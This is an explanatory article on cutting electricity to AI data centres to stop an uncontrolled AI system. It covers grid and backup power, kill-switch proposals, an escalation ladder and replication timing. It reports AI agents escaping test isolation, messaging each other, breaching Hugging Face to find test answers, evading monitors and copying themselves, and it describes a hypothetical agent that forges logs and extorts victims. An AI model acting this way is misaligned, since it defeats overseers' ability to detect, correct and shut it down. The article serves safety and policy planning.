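# Cutting the electricity to AI data centres in an emergency: design, legal authority and feasibility

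## What a power cut-off for AI data centres is and who has proposed one

A power cut-off means deliberately stopping all electricity to the computers in a data centre, both from the public grid and from on-site batteries and generators. During 2026, legislators, campaigners and researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom debated it as a last resort against an AI system that its operators could no longer control. The reasoning is that AI models run on computers, which need electricity, and people can switch electricity off. The two main difficulties are that engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails, and that a finished AI model is a file, which anyone who holds it can copy to other computers.

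### Data centres and their electricity

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and the cooling and electrical equipment they need. Some belong to a single company that uses all the computers itself. In others, called colocation data centres, the owner supplies space, power and cooling to several tenants who bring their own computers, so an AI company's hardware may be in the same building as a bank's. Sites built specially for AI are newer and much larger. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks them through satellite imagery and permits, and its *AI data centers* describes warehouses of specialised chips that use as much power as small cities. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

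These sites do two kinds of work. Training builds a model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months to adjust a very long list of numbers, the weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to work as an agent that carries out a long task with software tools and little supervision. Inference takes far less hardware. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that the sites that could run a given system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Cutting the power at a training site halts the training, but it does not erase the weights, which sit on storage that keeps its contents without electricity, or stop copies already running elsewhere.

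Engineers call the power that a customer draws its load, and they measure it in megawatts (MW) or, for the biggest sites, gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November 2026:

| Site | Power the computers can draw now |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | about 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | about 946 MW |
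| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | about 824 MW |

The computers at New Carlisle can draw as much power as more than 800,000 American homes, each of which uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.2 kilowatts on average. Cooling adds to that. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Companies plan far bigger loads. According to Quartz (2026), Stargate, the building programme that OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank, had about 7 GW of planned capacity by May, towards a target of 10 GW.

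These are the publicly known sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. A planner who worked only from this list, the best public one, could therefore miss more than half of the capacity.

Power stations feed electricity into a network of high-voltage lines. A grid operator, such as PJM Interconnection in much of the eastern United States or the National Energy System Operator in Great Britain, balances supply and demand across the region but generally doesn't own the lines. A utility or network company owns them and runs them to a substation at or near the data centre. There, transformers lower the voltage, and circuit breakers can disconnect the customer from the lines. A circuit breaker is a heavy switch that can safely interrupt a large current, and the company that owns it can usually open it remotely from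 a control room.

A power cut-off has to disconnect a data centre from the grid and also stop its batteries, backup generators and any other on-site generation. Grid disconnection, which means opening the breakers on every incoming line, normally leaves the computers running. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), in effect a large bank of batteries, powers them for some minutes while the generators start. Some sites also generate their own power, for example with gas turbines or fuel cells, and can keep running for as long as the fuel lasts.

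### Three meanings of "kill switch"

Politicians and newspapers use "kill switch" for at least three different acts, which differ in who performs them and in what counts as success.

One of them protects the grid. When supply runs short, a grid operator can have customers disconnected on purpose so that the rest of the network keeps working. The industry's name for this is load shedding, and a data centre is an obvious candidate because a handful of breakers can remove as much load as a city. What the computers are doing is irrelevant. If the site's own generators take over, so much the better, since the grid has its relief and the customer loses nothing. Against a dangerous AI system the same outcome would be a failure. There is an environmental version of the idea too: Alexander and Grunewald (2026), in *Why we need a "kill-switch" for Shrimp Jesus*, want a switch for data centres during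 heatwaves, when British households face limits on water, and they say expressly that rogue machines are not the reason. (Shrimp Jesus is a genre of AI-generated picture that spread on Facebook.)

A model-level shutdown differs from a power cut-off in that the company running the AI model carries it out in software. The company can stop the model's processes, close users' accounts or cancel the credentials that an agent uses to reach other systems. The best-known American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, takes this approach and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow, suspend or shut down their models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explained that the bill meant technical steps by the company "rather than a physical switch". AI companies have also begun to build their own controls of this kind. Axios' *The scramble to build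 AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's arrangement, in which one AI system monitors the written reasoning of another and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

This kind of brake works only if somebody notices the problem. In trials Anthropic reported for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, automated monitors faced 40 simulated attacks ten times each. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. The brake also works only if the company is willing to act and still controls the machines running the model.

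The power cut-off is for cases where those conditions fail. It treats the AI system as a load and stops the hardware, whatever the software is doing and whether or not the developer cooperates. Between it and the model-level shutdown lies the facility-level shutdown, in which the data centre's operator switches the computers off from inside the site. A government that orders an operator to close a data centre is asking for a facility-level shutdown. If the operator refuses or cannot be reached, somebody else has to deal with the breakers, the batteries and the generators, and most published proposals stop before that point. (A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security would build the control into the hardware, with chips that run only while they hold a valid authorisation. Axios notes that today's versions would need hardening against attempts to get round them.)

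The emergency that would justify a power cut-off is usually called loss of control. Colgan and colleagues use the research institute RAND's definition, which is "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They distinguish it from human misuse and ordinary system failure, because in both of those the authorities can order an owner to act. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the catastrophic cases into those where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". A power cut-off can only apply to the "extremely costly" cases. For the impossible ones, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that there is less for an AI system to attack.

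### The July 2026 incident

Campaigners were already asking for a shutdown power before the summer of 2026, when an accident at OpenAI gave them an example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the accident. The company had reduced the safeguards on several models to test how well they could attack software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another on an internal server and to get online. Many were stuck on test questions that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and they looked for the answers on outside services.

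One of those was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 12 July, the agents got into accounts there, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Early press reports attributed the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later attributed most of it to a research model that it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

For several days, Hugging Face knew that it was under attack but could not have told any authority which data centre to switch off. It went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Agents had left their first unauthorised message on 12 May. An internal team saw some of the behaviour late that month, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not learn of its importance. Hugging Face disclosed the attack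 on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

Nobody needed to cut the power, because OpenAI ran the models itself and could shut them down. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the main model's weights. This model-level shutdown was late but sufficient. According to Axios, OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

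Whether this was loss of control in RAND's sense is debatable. Booth cites observers who regard it as the first real case, and OpenAI itself uses the phrase "warning shot", but the immediate damage was small. Other cases soon came to light. According to an article from the office of Ted Lieu, who co-wrote the American bill, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had got into outside companies' systems. In those cases a vendor had mistakenly left the internet connection open. Britain's AI minister reviewed the whole series for Parliament in September. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, stressed that all the incidents arose in testing or development, and that known security measures together with thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. That is a fair reason not to treat the July incident as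 a rehearsal for catastrophe, but according to the same statement, the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards.

### Who wants the power, and who doubts it

Two days later, on 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, with support from several AI safety groups (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

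The UK Parliament had started earlier, and its proposals dealt more directly with the data centres themselves. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs from more than one party backed it. After the July incident, peers in the House of Lords called for the same kind of emergency powers, as Kelly (2026) reported in early September in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

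Campaigners argue that a state should hold such a power before it needs it. ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the amendment, speaks of "last resort powers" in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and Sobel has compared the harm an uncontrolled superintelligent AI could cause with that of a nuclear strike. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, makes the narrower, more defensible argument that attackers might use British data centres, or somebody might develop a dangerous system in one, and that a government that cannot "pull the plug" on its own soil is not sovereign over AI. In the United States, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Computer Weekly that no advanced model should go into use without a reliable off switch, though he was endorsing a switch controlled by the developer.

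The British government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). This is correct, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models beyond the reach of British law, and a breaker in Britain stops only computers in Britain. But it does not fully answer Miotti, whose concern is with those computers. The matter is also unsettled in Parliament. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements. Twelve days later, Andy Burnham called on all nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).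 Some critics object to the switch itself, as in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

Colgan and colleagues at Brown take a position between those of the campaigners and the officials. They treat disconnection from the grid as the last of six escalating responses, worth having only for a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and whose developer cannot or will not stop it. The company deals with less serious cases in software. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, governments might quickly override legal obstacles, so the case for preparing a lawful power does not depend on such emergencies. An agent that can re-establish itself on other machines faster than anyone can find it and issue an order would probably survive the shutdown of any one data centre. Colgan and colleagues conclude that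 neither the US federal government nor the states could currently cut a system's electricity both quickly and lawfully, even in the cases where doing so would be useful.

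## Deciding whether cutting the power would stop the system

Before anyone works out which breakers to open, somebody has to decide whether opening them would stop the AI system. It may not if the system also runs in other buildings or if nobody knows which building it runs in. Even if cutting the power would stop the system, a narrower step might work sooner and do less damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that an off switch is a practical safeguard for a model on known machines, provided people notice the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and can stop that equipment without creating a greater hazard.

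### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last resort because it is the most disruptive and least precise response. The earlier responses are all meant to stop the system with less disruption.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the deployer (the firm that puts the model to use) | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
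| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelling credentials | The developer or the cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Model-level shutdown | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Facility-level shutdown | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is itself compromised, and a court order takes time |
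| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the colocation operator | One missed path keeps the system online, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6. Grid disconnection | The utility, the grid operator, the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

The first two rungs already look weak. Colgan and colleagues say testing has shown signs that agents may be able to evade monitoring. They also say agents have obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

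Cutting the power becomes relevant only when every less drastic measure has failed, and Colgan and colleagues see four ways for that to happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. The developer may be unable to act, because the system is acting on its own. The system may be compromised, so that its own credentials and monitoring work against the people trying to control it. Or the people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on this last problem, in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to make sense of a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and recommend a response to the president.

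A capable system can cause these four failures itself, so they are not independent. It can persuade, deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, break into the computers that would carry out the order, or feed its operators false data so that nobody thinks anything is wrong. If the failures were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, all four would coincide in one emergency out of 10,000, and a planner could reasonably ignore the case. Colgan and colleagues instead treat all four happening together as the situation a hostile system would try to bring about.

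Climbing the ladder strictly in order can lose time to failed attempts, each of which may reveal to the system that people are trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher separates accidents from adversaries for this reason. In an accident, many agents might compete so fast that they drain a financial market before anyone can step in. Gruetzemacher recommends handling such cases with automatic circuit-breakers that people install beforehand and can reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. Against a system that adapts to each countermeasure, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation, with human authorisation and verification. That is slower, so a planner facing a hostile system should prepare the upper rungs while others are still trying the lower ones, and should skip any rung that the facts have already ruled out.

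### A rented agent in a shared building

Colgan and colleagues give a hypothetical case from the middle range of danger, where a power cut might be useful. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer doesn't publish them, and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on capacity the firm leases in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people defending against it. It also supplies the firm with false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

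What would a planner do at each rung?

The planner can't rely on the firm's logs, because the agent could have edited them. The planner needs evidence that the agent can't edit: the victims' own records, internet carriers' traffic data, and readings from the electricity meter on the firm's racks, provided the meter reports to the building's owner and not through the firm's computers. The meter can't show what the computers are doing, only how much power they use, but that is enough to reveal that they are running at full load when the logs record them as idle.

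Cancelling credentials one at a time won't work, because the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified billing relationship and nobody has a complete list. Freezing the firm's entire account with each supplier is cruder but safer. The agent would still have access to the systems of a few hundred victims, each of which would have to remove that access itself.

The model's developer can't switch the agent off, because its licence covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the hardware. The planner should still call the developer, which knows how large the model is and therefore what kind of machine could run another copy. The firm can stop its own computers, but someone must first convince it that its logs are false.

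The colocation operator has the most useful switch, because it can usually turn off the electricity to one tenant's racks and leave every other tenant running. In most such buildings the batteries and generators are upstream of the rack breakers, so opening those breakers cuts off the backup supply as well. This is a facility-level shutdown limited to the hardware that needs stopping. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes how a switch in the physical infrastructure can disconnect anything from a single chip to a whole data centre, with broader cuts doing more collateral damage.

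The operator can also unplug the firm's network cables. If the operator refuses, the authorities have to go to the carriers. A colocation building may have many carriers, since some of these buildings exist largely to let networks connect to one another.

Grid disconnection comes last and fits this case badly. It would cut the normal supply to every tenant in the building, and the generators would then start and keep the agent running. Colgan and colleagues therefore think a court order is the realistic route when private firms won't act. However, Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explained that a court might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

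Four tests follow from the ladder and the case:

1. Does anyone know which hardware the system runs on?
2. Are all the running copies on that hardware, or at least all the copies that matter?
3. Have narrower steps failed, or would they take too long?
4. Would waiting do more harm than cutting the power?

The invented case passes the first test, because a lease connects the firm to particular racks. Nobody can tell whether it passes the second, because the agent has spent weeks inside hundreds of other networks. It fails the third as long as the building's operator is willing to help. Going straight to the utility would therefore be a mistake, even though the agent is dangerous and the building is known.

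Feldgoise and colleagues also ask who owns the switch, how to contact them, and how anybody will verify that it worked. Planners can prepare for these questions before an incident by listing night-time telephone numbers for data centre operators and agreeing whose meter readings will count as proof.

### Finding the hardware

Training is easier to locate than inference. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so the work happens at one or a few sites, in buildings that satellites can photograph. Copies of a finished model can run independently, so a company can spread them over many ordinary buildings, and someone who has stolen or licensed the weights needs only enough hardware to run one copy.

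Power data can therefore be used to find a training site but not an agent. A server with eight current AI chips draws about 12 kW, as much as ten American homes. That is only 1/2,500 of the load of a 30 MW colocation data centre, too little to distinguish from ordinary hourly variation.

Investigators would normally work backwards from the victims. An attacked organisation's logs contain the internet addresses the intruder connected from, and public registers show which company holds each address. If that company rents out computers, its records link the address to a customer and show what the customer rented, for how long, and in which building and rack. The landlord of a colocation data centre knows which racks belong to which tenant, but it bills for space, power and cooling and may not know what the computers do.

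Each link in this chain may belong to a different company, and if the agent connects through machines it has already broken into, the chain fails at the first link. In July, Hugging Face had the victim's half of the evidence and still didn't know whose models were attacking it. Billing records help to find an agent that somebody already suspects, but they do little to raise suspicion. In the Brown case, they would lead to a real firm with a verified account and a valid lease.

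Official registers could shorten the search. In Britain the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel tried to amend, would regulate data centres for the first time. The version the government introduced in November 2025 covers sites with a computing load of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW where a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to identify themselves to the regulator and report serious cyber incidents. This would give planners an address and a contact, but it wouldn't show which tenant runs which model. It would also leave out sites under 1 MW, which could each hold up to about 80 of the eight-chip servers.

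Some researchers would register the chips themselves. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, wrote that authorities can't inspect or shut down AI hardware unless they know where it is, and they rated the ways of finding out by how ready the technology was:

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High: no technological hurdles |
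| Periodic inspections of data centres | High |
| Continuous monitoring of data centres | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in a small number of declared data centres | Medium: needs significant effort |
| Chips that verify their own location remotely | Low: no working prototype |

Governments lack the laws and staff for the measures rated "high". Barnett and colleagues also warn that tracking chips becomes harder the longer it is delayed, because those already sold have to be traced. Even a perfect chip register would only narrow the search to the buildings capable of running the system. To find the rack, a planner would still need the billing records or a cooperative operator.

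### Copies on other machines

The strongest objection to a power cut-off is that the system may no longer be only in the building. Colgan and colleagues, who concede that a fast enough agent would escape, add that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. The condition for a useful cut is then

time to find the system + time to decide + time to cut the power < time to copy and restart elsewhere.

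Rough figures suggest that a system with access to its weights, a fast connection and somewhere to send them would copy itself out before people cut the power, even if the breakers opened instantly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Sending it takes about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit per second, a speed many offices have, and 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. People can take much longer to respond. In July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs nine days after the attack on Hugging Face started, and more than two months after the agents' first unauthorised message.

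It is disputed whether today's systems can do all of that, and the evidence has changed during the year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems in ordinary use did not consistently show the abilities needed for loss of control. In laboratories they showed rudimentary forms of these abilities, but usually failed in basic ways or were caught. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two models on the steps of replication. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other steps were less even. The institute's wider findings of December 2025 were that skills related to self-replication were increasing, with no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to techUK's summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

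A more worrying result came in May 2026, when *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that models whose weights anyone can download had broken into simple targets and copied themselves there without human help. The leading commercial models succeeded considerably more often on the same targets. However, these targets were easier to break into than a defended company's systems. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, compared two studies from 2025 and rated one as weak evidence for autonomous replication and the other as weak evidence against it. Neither study showed a system keeping itself going through a realistic series of challenges, such as acquiring resources, avoiding detection and expanding.

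The cautious findings deserve less weight than their number suggests, because most of them describe old models. The two models in the British tests were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are several generations behind. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that the length of task agents can finish alone doubles about every seven months, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives a more recent figure of four months. At those rates, a year-old result understates current agents by a factor of three to eight on this measure. The July incident also happened outside the laboratory, and OpenAI's models got online through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. A system trying to copy itself would need the same ability to break out and get into other companies' servers, as well as access to its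 own weights.

To meet that last requirement, an agent running on a closed model would normally have to break into its developer's or host's systems, because the weights are kept on servers that its own workspace can't reach. In the Brown case, the weights are on machines that the firm leases and the agent may be able to control. If a model's weights are public, the agent doesn't need to steal them. According to techUK, such models were only about four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

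Defenders of the power cut-off can reasonably reply that a copy needs somewhere to run. Holding the terabyte model above in memory takes roughly eight top-end AI chips, and a good gaming computer has about a thirtieth of the necessary capacity. Axios observed that there is no single plug to pull because very strong systems run across many computers. That also limits where the system can go, since each copy needs a cluster of that size, and such clusters are expensive, mostly in professional hands and often fully booked. *Signals in the Noise* describes a loop in which an agent with more computing power becomes more capable and can then get still more resources. Cutting off the large sites works against that loop even if some small copies survive.

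How reassuring this is depends on what the agent has to copy. Much of an agent is an ordinary program that holds its instructions and passwords and sends requests to a model over the internet. That program fits on nearly any device, but it can't work without the model, and the company hosting the model can refuse its requests without a power cut. A small model can also run almost anywhere, but it is less capable. The difficult case is a strong model that has money. The agent in the Brown case collects payments from its victims and could rent other servers under a false name, perhaps in another country. Scarce hardware would slow it down, but planners shouldn't count on that to keep the system in one place for weeks.

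The result of the second test therefore depends mainly on how long the system has been active. In the first hours all the copies may well be in one building, but after several weeks of undetected activity a planner should assume they aren't. A fairly easy way to check is to cut the site's network connections briefly and see whether the attacks on victims continue. If they do, the agent is also running somewhere else. If they stop, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because a copy elsewhere may have instructions to wait. Disconnecting the network also prevents further copying, so it should happen before the power cut or at the same time. A site that loses only its grid supply can keep sending data for as long as its batteries and generators last.

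A system can survive a successful power cut in stored copies. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the system from operating, from neutralisation, which removes it, and warns that a contained system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices or may restart when the restrictions end. Cutting the power achieves only containment, so anyone who orders it also needs a plan for examining the disks before the electricity comes back.

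### Waiting, and depending on the system

The fourth test compares two losses, and time affects both. Waiting gives investigators time to find the other copies and rule out a false alarm, but it also gives the system time to make more copies. Some harm can't be undone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that once other people or machines have acted on a system's outputs, stopping the system doesn't reverse the consequences. A planner can partly avoid the choice between waiting and acting by starting with the step that is easiest to reverse, such as disconnecting a network, which can be reconnected in minutes. Automated limits can also respond to a warning sign before anyone understands the cause, which makes sense where a mistaken shutdown would do little harm.

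Shutting down some AI systems by mistake would do serious harm, and the number of such systems is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, December 2026) that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If a hospital or a power company relies on a model, the people who would order a cut have to weigh the harm to patients or customers against the danger from the model.

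Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to the machines, but be unwilling to switch them off because it has no workable alternative. Its control has weakened even though it can still cut the power. Gruetzemacher goes further and counts extreme dependence as a form of accidental loss of control, in which people have lost the skills to manage without AI or can't collectively decide to turn it off.

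This argument is sound, but organisations can change the outcome by keeping staff who know the manual procedure, maintaining an independent fallback and practising the changeover. A fallback helps with a power cut-off only if it uses a different model or none. If a hospital's AI service switches automatically to a second data centre running the same model, patients are safe, but the dangerous model is running again within seconds. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point in general terms, noting that redundancy preserves essential services during a shutdown but extra instances of the hazardous process make it harder to interrupt.

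Gruetzemacher expects decision-makers to be more willing to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know that the harm will be manageable, which is another reason to have better fallbacks. An official who expects a power cut to close hospitals will wait for more certainty, and every hour of delay helps a hostile system.

### If the system is already everywhere

Cutting the power at a few sites does not stop a system that has spread across the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against such a system, and none of the options looks reliable.

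The most violent method is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead detonated in space produces a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. The strongest fields cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per detonation, so Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even that many might not work, because a metal-clad building without windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse would probably do more damage to the electricity grid, which people also depend on, than to the data centres. To other nuclear powers, the detonations would look exactly like a first strike.

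Shutting down the internet would be less destructive and still enormously harmful, since industrial controls, finance and public safety all use it. Vermeer considers three methods:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew their announcements, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. Most of those carriers are probably outside the United States, and a capable system might set up other routes.
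- **Disabling the address book.** The domain name system translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but software can use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical disconnection.** More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, either active or planned, make a complete break impossible. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic.

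All three would at best contain the system. People would then have to remove it from each machine and coordinate that work without the internet. Vermeer also considers releasing specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue system for computing power or to hunt it down, but judges these programs speculative and liable to get out of control themselves.

Vermeer left power cuts out of the study because they are local, but suggests that cutting power to a cluster of data centres or to a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. A regional cut would affect much more than a cut to one cluster. Vermeer cites a 2016 estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, so a regional cut there would also shut down part of the internet.

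## Finding every source of power at a site

Once investigators know which building to switch off, a planner needs a list of everything in and around it that can supply electricity, starting with the utility connection. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

### From the substation to the rack

*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) traces the path of electricity through a large site. Where the line comes in, a transformer lowers the voltage to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts. Cables carry this "medium voltage" around the site through switchgear, a row of metal cabinets containing circuit breakers. The backup generators connect at this level. Nearer the computers, a second transformer lowers the voltage to about 400 volts. The electricity then passes through the UPS and power distribution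 units, which divide it among the racks. A power supply in each rack converts it to the low-voltage direct current that the servers use.

A transfer switch, or a pair of breakers that does the same job, is installed upstream of the UPS. It disconnects the building from the grid before connecting it to the generators, because a generator feeding a dead line could kill a utility worker repairing it. A large campus has many of these chains in parallel, each with its own batteries.

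If the utility opens its breakers, nothing changes for the computers in the first second. Most UPS units at large sites continuously convert the grid's alternating current to direct current and back, with a battery connected to the direct-current link between the two conversions. When the grid voltage disappears, the UPS shuts off its input side and the battery feeds the link, so the output never stops. In a simulation in *Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026), the UPS switched to battery after 0.2 seconds, and the voltage inside the computers' power supplies stayed steady. Some sites save energy by bypassing the conversion during normal operation. Their UPS units take up the load within a few milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

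From the grid, a data centre that switches to backup power looks as if it has shut down. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a campus with 2 GW of computers moving to battery. The power it drew from the grid fell by 1.976 GW, while the computers went on using about 1.947 GW. Data centres in northern Virginia moved roughly 3,000 MW to backup supplies in the same way on 22 July 2026 (Henry, *Large Load Risk*). Because the utility's meter can't prove that a cut has worked, somebody has to read a meter on the computers' side of the UPS.

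The generators start during the first minute. Data centres typically require them to start in 10 to 30 seconds, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical, and diesel engines generally start faster than gas turbines. Once the generators are running steadily, the transfer switch connects them and the batteries begin to recharge. Cooling systems often have no battery backup. TechTarget's *Calculate UPS battery backup time to prepare for power failure* warns that rooms heat up faster than people realise, so if the generators fail, heat may stop the computers before the batteries are empty.

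Generators sometimes fail to take over. The electrical equipment maker ABB describes a storm in which an Amazon data centre lost utility power and its servers began to go down after about seven minutes, because the servers and cooling had drained the UPS. The generators needed another ten minutes to stabilise, then powered the site for more than 30 hours. The unintended shutdown lasted only 20 minutes, and a planner could not rely on such a failure happening.

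After the first minute, the site can run for as long as it has fuel. *Diesel vs Gas Generator*, an online buyer's guide, puts this at 24 to 72 hours or more for diesel stored on site. The guide is weak evidence on its own, but the Amazon case falls within its range. Meier and colleagues note that backup generators usually run for at least 20 to 30 minutes once started, so a site will not return to the grid straight away even if the utility closes its breakers again.

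Air pollution rules limit how long diesel generators may run, but they won't prevent a data centre from using them in an emergency. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that generators on the scale of a gigawatt could emit 100 tons of pollutants, the annual threshold for a major federal permit, in a few hours. In July 2026, a resident of Sterling, Virginia, complained to the state's environmental regulator after a data centre there had run its backup generators for almost 24 hours. The regulator's director replied that the agency had no authority to stop the generators because the site had lost its main supply, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*.

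### How long a 100 MW site can keep going

Take a site that draws 100 MW and has five minutes of battery and 48 hours of diesel. The battery must hold

100 MW × 5/60 hours = 8.3 MWh

and the generators must produce

100 MW × 48 hours = 4,800 MWh, or 4.8 GWh.

A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour of electricity. To supply 4.8 million kWh, the tanks must therefore hold about 1.3 million litres, roughly half an Olympic swimming pool.

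Five minutes is realistic for a colocation site but not for every data centre. Meier and colleagues give these common battery times:

| Type of site | UPS run time at full load |
|---|---|
| Hyperscale (very large, usually serving one company) | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Cloud and colocation | 5 minutes |
| Serving financial customers | 10 to 15 minutes |

Older buildings may have a longer UPS runtime. The norm was 30 minutes in 2010, according to Jason Agee's *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*. Some newer designs put small batteries in the racks themselves. These last tens of seconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, so a rack with its own battery stays on briefly even after someone opens the breaker that feeds it.

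All these times assume full load. At a tenth of the load, the batteries in the example would last about 50 minutes. A 1 MW UPS with 83 kWh of battery could power a single eight-chip AI server drawing 12 kW for nearly seven hours, though the UPS's own consumption would shorten that. An AI system that controlled the machines could shut down those it didn't need and keep one copy running, so it would be a mistake to assume that the batteries are flat after five minutes.

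For diesel, the calculation also has to include deliveries:

run time = fuel in the tanks ÷ (fuel burned per hour − fuel delivered per hour)

At 100 MW the generators burn 27,000 litres an hour. A road tanker carries about 34,000 litres, so one tanker every 75 minutes would keep the site running indefinitely. The table shows what happens if ten tankers a day get through.

| Load | Fuel burned per hour | Run time, no deliveries | Run time, ten tankers a day |
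|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 27,000 litres | 48 hours | 4.2 days |
| 75 MW | 20,250 litres | 64 hours | 8.9 days |
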